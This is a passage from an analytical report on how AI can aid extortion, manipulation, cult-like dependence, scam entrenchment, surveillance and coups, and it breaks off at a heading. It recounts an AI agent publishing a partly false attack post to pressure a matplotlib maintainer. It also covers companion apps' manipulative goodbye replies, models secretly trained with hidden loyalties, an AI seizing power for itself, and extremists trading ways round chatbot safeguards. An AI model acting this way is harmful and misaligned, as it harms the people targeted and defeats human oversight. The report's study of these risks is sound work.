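The evidence on AI consists mostly of advertisements. Neves, who leads a team that monitors extremist groups for the company Moonshot, found sellers offering AI tools in the network's Telegram channels. One tool, still in development, was supposed to search databases for "victims". The seller of another claimed it could find and expose someone's personal details in seconds, and an earlier version of the tool's website listed the administrator of a channel involved in sextortion as a contact. These advertisements show that people in the network expect demand for such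 tools, but not how many members use them or whether those members have harmed more children as a result.

Neves thinks extremists in general are still well behind cybercriminals in using AI, but that the gap could close because some people are both. This is plausible, since a member who can use AI to sort stolen company files could also use it to sort a child's messages. But the documented harm depends heavily on people willing to spend long periods tormenting a child, and AI does not obviously make such people more common.

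### When denial becomes more believable

Easy fabrication also helps victims in one way. If everyone knows that anyone can fake a photograph, a person threatened with a real one can say it is fake. Suppose, in the first example, that half the audience believes the denial and this halves the $10,000 loss. Paying is then worth at most $1,000 to the victim, down from $2,000. If enough people doubted every picture, this kind of extortion would make little money.

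YJLC notes that AI-made abuse imagery is often difficult to tell from real imagery. An abuser could therefore claim that genuine recordings a victim has kept as proof were made with AI.

Being able to say an image is fake probably protects victims of sextortion less than the arithmetic suggests. A fake can humiliate a teenager even if every classmate knows it is fake. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports to the British service were about images that the children themselves thought were fake, so being able to deny them was evidently not enough. A parent or teacher who believes the denial can still make the threat less frightening, particularly if the victim mainly fears that people will think the picture is real.

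Denial is even less useful to a company whose records have been stolen. Outsiders can check a salary list against what they know, and a stolen card number works whether or not the company admits it is real. The simulated ransom note in Anthropic's 2025 report offers a list of the stolen files and some samples as proof. Public scepticism about photographs and recordings therefore does little to help companies in this position.

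### An AI agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project had reserved that task for people new to programming. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

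In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh describes the attack as about 1,100 words long, personalised and partly false. He believes it was meant to shame him into accepting the code. It didn't work, and the project later decided the change was not worth making. The agent eventually published an apology.

This was not quite extortion, because the agent published its attack without first offering to withhold it if Shambaugh gave in. But an agent with a record of retaliating could pressure the next maintainer without making a threat, since that person would have reason to expect a published attack if they refused.

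The agent's anonymous operator came forward after six days and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said that most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The instructions that defined the agent's personality called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down, but they also told it not to be an asshole. They didn't mention attacking anyone. The agent could edit these instructions, so the operator may not have written all of them.

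Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. To support the first possibility, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. This is good evidence that an AI system wrote the text, but weaker evidence about who decided to retaliate, because the public record would look the same if the operator had ordered the attack in a short message. Shambaugh acknowledges that the operator's account cannot be verified and that nobody outside has seen the agent's full logs.

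The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog rather than to his reply or the original discussion. This is only his impression, but it suggests that a denial helps mainly with people who see it. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI system had made up. It withdrew the article and admitted the error.

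Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could research, defame and blackmail thousands of people. His own case involved one agent, one target and no demand for money, so it supports only part of that forecast. It shows that a publicly available agent could research a stranger and publish an attack with little or no human work. He was better placed than most people to respond, because he had a blog and reporters wanted to hear from him. For someone with almost no presence online, a similar post might be the first thing a prospective employer finds.

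## Cult-like influence and emotional dependence

Extortionists control people mainly through fear, but Lawrence Ray also turned his victims against the people who might have contradicted him. An AI system can give someone attention at any hour, keep a record of what they confide, and write in as many voices as its operator wants. These abilities resemble some of what holds closed groups together, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary users of chatbots and companion apps.

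### What "cult-like" can mean

People often call any group they disapprove of a "cult", so the table instead lists five conditions that an outsider could in principle measure, along with what an AI system might contribute to each.

| Condition | What one could measure | What an AI system could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Hours a week spent with people outside the group | Company and advice that replace time with other people |
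| Rising commitments | How much money, time or private information each new request involves | A record of what the person has already agreed to or confided |
| One source of approval | How much of the person's praise and advice comes from one place | Constant attention and agreement |
| Apparent unanimity | How often the person hears anyone disagree | Many artificial voices with the same opinion |
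| Cost of leaving | What the person would lose | A companion they would miss, or secrets an operator could use |

A strict monastery might meet most of these conditions, and its members might be glad they joined. The conditions measure how hard it is to doubt or leave, not whether anyone is extracting something from the members.

### Weak evidence on brainwashing, strong evidence on conformity

The idea that groups can "brainwash" people rests on little research. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton based his influential account of "thought reform" on interviews with 15 Chinese refugees and 25 Westerners whom the Chinese communists had imprisoned. He had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show how many people went through the same treatment without changing their beliefs. Steven Hassan's BITE model, which describes control over behaviour, information, thought and emotion, is popular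 with former members of such groups, but nobody tested it quantitatively until Hassan did in his 2020 doctoral dissertation. The American Psychological Association declined to endorse theories of brainwashing in new religious movements because the science was not rigorous enough.

Research on conformity is much stronger. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors in the room had given the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence*, by Franzen and Mader, reports that Asch's 123 subjects gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials, and that 44 close replications averaged 25%. Franzen and Mader's own replication found a rate of about a third.

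The same experiments also show how often people resist. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that Asch's subjects contradicted a unanimous group about two-thirds of the time. When more than 80% of the group gave the wrong answer but at least one person did not, the subjects contradicted the majority 95% of the time. Dissent had a similar effect when Stanley Milgram told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. About 65% went up to the maximum voltage, but only 10% did so after seeing two other people refuse.

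Asch's conformity experiments suggest that a single doubter can make it much easier for others to disagree, which gives the leader of a closed group a good reason to expel doubters. However, Asch's subjects were judging lines among strangers for a few minutes. Members of a sect may depend on each other for housing and friendship, which could make dissent harder than it was in the laboratory.

### Several chatbots that agree

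An operator can easily make an opinion look unanimous by running several chatbots that share it. Earlier experiments left it unclear whether people conform to machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that one version of Asch's experiment with robots found significant conformity and another did not. Children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed two social issues with one, three or five chatbots, which presented the same arguments in every condition. Groups of chatbots shifted opinions more than a single chatbot did, and participants felt more pressure to agree with them. Five chatbots were no more persuasive than three, and more people in the five-chatbot condition moved away from the position being argued. Younger participants were easier to influence.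 Each condition had only about 30 people, so the comparison between three and five chatbots is fairly uncertain.

People have a good reason to take agreement seriously when advisers are independent. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 and all three are wrong with a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. If the question has only two possible answers and the three agree, the chance that they are right is:

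0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

Suppose three AI advisers are each right about 70% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same instructions, they will nearly always agree, and the chance that they are right stays at about 70% when they do. Someone who does not know they are copies will trust their agreement far too much. An operator can exploit this without any of the emotional ties of a closed group.

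In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how 348 people used advice from panels of AI advisers that were each right 70% of the time. Participants read a profile and made a prediction, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw each adviser's prediction and reasons before giving a final answer. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers mostly agreed, people followed them too readily. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

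A machine can apparently serve as Asch's dissenter too. This makes artificial unanimity fragile, because a follower who asks an unrelated chatbot for a second opinion may get a different answer. To prevent this, an operator would need to control which systems the follower consults, as Ray controlled which people his victims spoke to. The people who run fake crowds in political campaigns have no such control over their audience.

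### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Most make money from advertisements, subscriptions or paid extras, so their makers gain when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave.

Researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellness and produced no such replies.

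These figures do not prove that the companies designed their apps to do this. On some apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai, so a possessive reply may sometimes come from how a user wrote the character. But the result for Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies.

Most chatbot conversations end without a goodbye. In three collections of real conversations that the researchers examined, one of them from Flourish, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. If the five apps had similar rates, about 4% to 9% of their conversations would include a manipulative farewell.

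The researchers then tested whether the replies work. In this experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (100-point scale) |
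|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Offers to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, though several of the replies seemed designed to cause guilt. The offer to say one more thing kept people there by making them curious, while the other replies mostly made them angry enough to answer back. Among 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

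The most effective reply also did the company the least harm, since it did not make people more eager to quit. But an extra 82 seconds is a small loss for the user, and almost anyone might ask what the "one more thing" was. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Its effect therefore does not seem to depend on an emotional bond, so we can learn little from the experiments about how hard it is to give up a companion after a year.

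There is some evidence that losing an AI companion can hurt. De Freitas and colleagues mention that when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described reactions resembling grief. A less scrupulous operator could threaten to remove a feature that users care about unless they pay more.

### Does talking to a chatbot make people lonelier?

A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

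The survey's researchers say that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link. An invented example shows how the link could appear even if AI had no effect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and 26% of the rest try an AI companion. There are then 150 lonely users and 182 others, so 45% of users are lonely:

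150 / (150 + 182) ≈ 0.45

Of the 668 people who don't use one, 150 (22%) are lonely. Users are twice as likely to be lonely, although in this example every lonely user was lonely before they started.

An experiment can avoid this problem by deciding at random who uses a chatbot and how. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

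People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so this result, like the survey, can't establish that longer use caused the difference. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could have caused the fall.

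For the same amount of use, people assigned the engaging voice were slightly less dependent and less lonely than those assigned text, so a more human chatbot does not simply make people more dependent. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier but less dependent than a free choice of topic. These comparisons are imperfect because they adjust for time spent, and the voice itself made people chat for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

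In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Compared with one day, two weeks without AI increased the number of people participants met in person and reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

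Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not companionship. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. An assistant may therefore slightly increase isolation even if nobody intends it and the user has no emotional attachment to it. The effect was small, and 42% of those who gave up AI for two weeks reported little or no change in their social interactions. Participants also knew which group they were in. The study probably left out the people most dependent on AI, because everyone had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week.

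By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who used an AI companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, although loneliness also fell in the control group. The two findings are compatible, because a conversation could make someone feel better for an hour and still replace a phone call to a friend.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

A group leader who remembers someone's fears and hopes can seem to understand them better than anyone else. A chatbot can store far more about a person, but the best experiment on whether this makes people feel closer to it found little effect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for relationship advice. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of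 a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had no personal information.

People felt about 0.15 points closer to the chatbot with each daily session, at the same rate whether or not it remembered them. Repeated contact therefore seems to matter more than memory, at least in the first week. People also found the chatbot more competent and useful over time.

Memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details they shared rose faster with the chatbot that remembered. It also averaged 3.3, compared with 3.0 for the chatbot with no information, although chance could explain that difference. People did not rate the conversations with the chatbot that remembered as more intimate, so a user might give an operator more personal details without noticing.

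After the five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one with no information were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been before. People who had used the version with the questionnaire showed no such decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this version seemed more like a machine and so was less of a substitute for a person, but this is a guess. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships could also have caused the decline.

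Akbulut's team also cites an experiment by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that flattering chatbots made conversations with people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. This is closer to the third condition in the table. A friend who sometimes disagrees takes more effort to talk to than a chatbot that never does, and someone who gradually stops calling that friend loses a person who might have challenged them.

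None of these experiments included an operator who asked for more and more. The week-long WhatsApp experiment on romance scams came closest, and it ended with a request to install a harmless app. Research on people has found only a weak "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which small commitments lead to larger ones.

### Chatbots steered by extremists

Recruiters for violent movements have long used personal attention. Working from Syria in 2015 and 2016, Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State (IS), recruited sympathisers through informal conversations on Facebook and Telegram. Yeo (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Recruit* that such recruitment is hard to expand because it takes a lot of labour. Yeo also argues that AI agents could eventually find vulnerable people, approach them under false identities and keep talking to them.

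Organised use of chatbots for radicalisation is so far a forecast, and Yeo finds no evidence that any group has done it. The documented uses of AI are mostly in propaganda. A pro-IS media outlet appears to have used AI to transcribe and translate the announcement of a new leader in 2023, and IS has used fake newsreaders to broadcast in several languages.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, reports that members of extremist forums exchange advice on getting round chatbots' safeguards and recommend services with weaker ones. It warns that lonely people could encounter chatbots that extremists have altered to promote their views. These chatbots would probably work better on people who are already curious about such views than on strangers. Extremists, like political campaigns, have difficulty finding an audience for a chatbot, but they don't have to find the people who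 look for one on a forum.

### Leaders of closed groups

There seems to be no well-documented case of a group leader using AI to control followers. It could still happen unnoticed, because closed groups reveal little about themselves, and a leader who asks a chatbot for sermons or comforting messages would look like any other user to the company that runs it.

A leader could, for example, tell members to confide in an assistant every evening and then read what they wrote. The assistant could answer doubts at once, in the leader's style, and alert the leader to anyone who was thinking of leaving. In a group of thousands, each member would get personal attention that no leader has time to give. An assistant would help much less with physical methods like Ray's. Small groups may not need one, because members can watch each other.

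### Attachments that nobody planned

In some of the most serious cases, no operator had a harmful aim. In 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, in which British-led troops shot hundreds of Indians. In the weeks before, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a Replika chatbot he had created and become romantically attached to. In 2023, a court sentenced him to nine years.

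The Lowy Institute says the chatbot Sarai encouraged Chail towards radicalisation, whereas Yeo thinks it reinforced beliefs he already had. Yeo reaches the same conclusion about two teenagers whom Singapore detained in 2024, after they had talked extensively with chatbots and pledged allegiance to IS. Even if Yeo is right, the chatbot may have mattered, because a friend who heard Chail's plan would probably have objected. Conformity research suggests that one objection can make a large difference. But Asch's subjects were under pressure from a group and Milgram's were given orders by an experimenter, whereas Chail had a plan of his own.

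Journalists and doctors have also described users whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, which is sometimes loosely called "AI psychosis". Some came to see the chatbot as a conscious being or a spiritual guide. A plausible cause is that models tend to agree with users, and training on people's approval can strengthen this tendency. Memory may also contribute. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk's team in which giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations made it seem more like a friend than a tool. It also made people more inclined to think that AI is conscious, but had no effect on their social and emotional health.

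Individual cases cannot show how often chatbots cause delusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that one person in 5,000 develops a serious delusion each year for unrelated reasons. That would be 100,000 users, many of whom would probably talk to the chatbot about their beliefs. Reports of such conversations would be common even if the chatbot had no effect. The chatbot could still make some of these people worse by agreeing with them, but to find out, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who used a less agreeable chatbot or none. There is even less evidence on quasi-religious groups that form around such beliefs, and it is unclear whether their members influence each other more than the chatbot influences them.

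## How exploitation becomes hard to reverse

Someone who wants to end an attachment to a chatbot can delete the app, though this may be painful. But many victims of fraud and extortion understand what is happening only after they have handed over money or pictures they cannot get back. Entrenchment can also protect an operator from prosecution, or a government from its own citizens. As in the earlier arithmetic, extraction lasts 1/q months on average, where q is the monthly chance that someone notices the extraction and it stops as a result.

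| Who is stuck | What makes notice less likely | What stops notice from ending the extraction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Shame | Irreversible payments and disclosures, the cost of leaving | Cases, interviews and reported losses |
| Authorities facing a rich operator | Respectable businesses as a front | Bribes, warnings of raids, political connections | Mostly allegations in one prosecution |
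| Citizens facing a government | Censorship, hidden loyalties in AI systems | Surveillance that prevents protest, fewer staff who could refuse orders | One statistical study of surveillance, otherwise argument |

### What a victim cannot take back

A card company can reverse a payment, and a bank can sometimes stop a transfer if the customer calls soon enough. But once cryptocurrency reaches a wallet that only the thief can open, no company can cancel the transfer. Thieves then make the money hard to follow by splitting it among scores of addresses and later collecting it in a few. *Questions swirl around US plans for record $15B Prince Group crypto seizure* reports that dozens of victims described financial ruin to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners. Noticing the fraud did not get their money back, and in many cases the police never answered their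 reports.

Intimate images are hard to withdraw because people copy them. Suppose ten people hold a copy and each has a 90% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that no copy survives is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With fifty people, it is 0.5%. Other disclosures last just as long, because a victim can't replace their face or medical history the way they can replace a card number. Old disclosures may also become more dangerous, since a thief who had no time to read a stolen archive in 2020 can now have a language model search it.

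Shame keeps many victims quiet, but how much this helps an operator depends on the number of victims. Suppose each victim has a one-in-seven chance of reporting the crime, independently of the others. An extortionist with one victim faces a 14% chance of a report. For a scammer with twenty victims, the chance of at least one report is much higher:

1 − (6/7)^20 ≈ 0.95

Silence therefore protects a person who controls a handful of followers much better than it protects a scam compound with thousands of victims. The compound's managers must assume that some police force will hear about them, so they gain more by making sure that complaints have no consequences.

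Legal businesses can also keep customers who know they are getting a bad deal. Suppose an AI assistant stores years of someone's notes and preferences, and moving to a rival would take $300 worth of effort. If the customer expects to need an assistant for another thirty months, the company can charge up to $10 a month more than the rival before the customer would be better off leaving. Leaving probably gets harder as the assistant stores more, and emotional dependence would make it harder still. This is ordinary economic reasoning about switching costs, and the figures are invented.

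### Profits that buy protection

An operator can also spend money on lowering q. Suppose a scheme takes $1 million a month and q is 0.1, so it lasts ten months on average and brings in $10 million. If a monthly bribe halves q, the scheme lasts twenty months, and the operator comes out ahead as long as:

($1,000,000 − bribe) × 20 > $10,000,000, or bribe < $500,000

An operator whose scheme takes $10,000 a month could afford a bribe of at most $5,000, which might not interest a senior official. Large operations can therefore buy protection that small ones can't. If AI raises an operator's income, it may also help them pay for protection, though nobody has shown this happening.

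The most detailed account of such protection comes from the American case against Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with more than 100 businesses in over thirty countries. An indictment unsealed in Brooklyn in October 2025 charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (US Department of Justice, 2025) alleges that the group ran at least ten scam compounds with forced labour behind its property and banking businesses. Chen's documents described two facilities in which 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 social media accounts. One associate boasted in 2022 that the scams had earned more than $30 million a day in 2018.

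The prosecutors say that Prince Group executives bribed officials to warn them of raids. One associate ran what the group called "risk control", which meant monitoring investigations and bargaining with foreign police. In May 2023, according to the indictment, an official in China's Ministry of Public Security told the associate that he could get members of the group "off the hook", and the associate offered to look after the official's son. Chen allegedly kept a ledger of hundreds of millions of dollars in reimbursements for bribes and luxury purchases, including a yacht worth more than $3 million for a senior official of a foreign government. If the boast about daily earnings was true, the group made enough to buy the yacht in less than three hours. Another senior official, for whom Chen had bought luxury watches worth millions, helped him get a diplomatic passport, which Chen used to visit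 the United States in 2023.

These are allegations, and a spokesperson for Prince Group says Chen is innocent. Some of the evidence looks careless. ICIJ found that a photograph meant to illustrate the group's violence had appeared on a Mongolian website in 2020, in a story about a man who got stuck in a lawn chair. A man prosecutors presented as another victim told ICIJ that he had been hurt in a drunken fight. These mistakes concern the violence and not the bribes, but they are a reason to be cautious about the other evidence until a court has tested it.

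Chen had access to powerful people. A photograph in Khaosod English's *Prince Group Chairman Chen Zhi Arrested and Deported to China* (2026) shows Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, receiving a delegation of investors that included Chen in April 2022. Prime ministers meet many investors, so the meeting is not evidence that Hun Sen knew of any crime.

In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited estimates that criminals were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on the affected governments to make a serious and sustained effort against corruption. Neither the estimates nor the appeal shows how many officials take money from the compounds, but the insiders' accounts of bought protection in the study of romance scams are similar to the account in the indictment.

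Chen's protection eventually failed. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on him. After months of international pressure, Cambodia extradited him to China in January 2026 (Bahgat, 2026, *Cambodia extradites suspected crypto scam boss to China*). In July he faced a further charge in China that could carry the death penalty (Zhang, 2026, *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury*). The Cambodian news site CEN reports that by October a Cambodian court had frozen nearly $1 billion in assets connected with the case and the authorities had detained six alleged ringleaders.

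Bribes in one country did not stop governments elsewhere from acting, but those governments took about ten years. Much of the alleged conduct predates ChatGPT, so the case is evidence about what an operator can buy with large profits, and we can learn little about AI from it. It is also unclear whether the compounds closed after their alleged owner was indicted. An AI-generated timeline in Caixin Global's *The Downfall of the Cyber Kingpin Behind the $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure* (2026) mentions recruitment advertisements for linked compounds still appearing in December 2025, two months after the indictment. This is weak evidence that the compounds stayed open, but managers could plausibly keep a compound running without its owner.

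### Seized money that victims cannot reach

American authorities also took control of 127,271 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion when they announced the seizure. *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* (US Department of Justice) calls the request to keep them the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. This looks like the best possible outcome for victims, because a government now holds the money.

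Five months later, the coins were worth about $9 billion, and the department had rejected claims from lawyers for hundreds of alleged victims, partly because the victims had not linked their own losses to these particular coins. Laundering makes that link very hard to establish, so it weakens victims' claims even after the police have seized the money. One lawyer, Daniel Thornburgh, spent a week in Cambodia interviewing dozens of former compound workers and found little that would help his clients. In a separate case about seized cryptocurrency, government lawyers argued that the victims' transfers "were made voluntarily nonetheless", even if the scammers had lied to them.

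The dates are also a problem for some victims. An unknown hacker reportedly stole the coins in 2020, and they sat untouched until 2024. Some of the frauds that prosecutors describe in most detail took place in 2021 and 2022. Chen's lawyers argue that money from those frauds cannot have become mixed with coins that were already dormant. If they are right, some victims could prove they were defrauded and still have no claim on this bitcoin.

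Governments may also compete for the proceeds. In October 2026 a court in Tianjin accepted a case in which prosecutors want to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoins linked to Qian Zhimin, who is in prison in Britain for laundering cryptocurrency. Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case* puts their value at about $5.1 billion. British police had already seized Qian's bitcoin, so repaying Chinese investors may depend on an agreement between the two governments.

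### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chen was vulnerable to governments he had not paid. A government that exploits its own citizens has no such authority above it, so the main threat to its power often comes from those citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government prevent unrest.

The researchers took 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers compared prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces, from one quarter to the next.

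When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mostly reacting to events.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases work. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers got round this by using the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China, and no police department controls thunderstorms. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. The researchers then asked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places where the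 police already owned more facial recognition. Their main estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × police facial recognition

In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought more cameras, though cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

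Beraja and colleagues checked whether better-run or more modern local governments could explain the result. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest. A prefecture's recent history of unrest did not explain the result either.

However, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The estimate for hospitals and schools was smaller (0.04 instead of 0.23), but the difference could be due to chance. Unrest was also very uneven, averaging 2.4 events per prefecture in each quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few restive places may strongly influence the figures. Only a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The researchers found similar results when they analysed protests, demands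 and threats separately. Because the data come from news reports, surveillance that frightened witnesses away from journalists would look the same as surveillance that prevented unrest. The researchers say that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed news of local unrest.

The study also found that the purchases improved the technology. Companies that received a police contract after local unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, and many of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers see a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases pay for better AI, and better AI makes unrest less likely. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and they did not measure whether a government that owns this technology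 stays in power longer.

### Fewer people who could refuse

Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This change was measured on a small scale, but it could matter much more if it spread to armies and ministries.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Until now, anyone who wanted to take or keep power illegally has needed thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they sometimes refuse. In August 1991, for example, elite Soviet troops did not carry out a planned assault on the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

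Suppose a plot needs 100 commanders, each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI systems that always obey replace 90 of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real commanders watch each other and don't decide independently, so the true figures would differ, but a plot is still safer for its leader when it needs fewer people.

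Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that loyalty could spread if governments adopted the model or if the company used it to build later ones. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems for long enough to out-plan everyone else, for instance in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. A hidden loyalty is a larger-scale version of the hidden aims in the experiments with shop assistants. Those experiments show that operators can give models such aims and that users often fail to notice them, but not that the aims would survive the scrutiny an army might apply.

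The calculation with commanders also suggests how the argument could fail. Copies of one model tend to make the same decision. If its developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders, all 90 replacements may refuse at once. The outcome would then depend on a few training decisions and on who can change them, rather than on the consciences of many people.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* raises a different problem for plotters, who would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. This would make it much easier for a system with its own goals to take power for itself. The risk might deter a sensible plotter, though plotters have misjudged their subordinates' loyalty before. No coup of this kind has happened, so the argument is based on how power has worked in the past.

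### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose influence over institutions without anyone planning it. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This gives people influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate, withhold taxes or stop paying attention. If AI takes over the work, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if every step looks sensible to those who take it.

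Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their income from AI could spend more on lobbying for rules that suit them. A government that taxed those companies instead of wages would depend less on its citizens' goodwill. Media produced mainly by AI could make the result seem normal. The usual comparison is with states funded by oil, many of which have been less responsive to their citizens than states that depend on taxing their citizens, though political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil.

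Nobody in this process sets out to exploit people. It matters for entrenchment because it would remove the means people have used to end exploitation in the past. Strikes, for example, don't put pressure on an employer who doesn't need the workers. However, people would still own property, hold legal rights and vote, and a majority could vote to share out the income from AI before they lost the power to do so. Democracies already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, and pensioners have considerable political influence. The argument is much stronger if voting also stops having any influence, but the economic reasoning does not establish that it would.

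### Who ends up in charge

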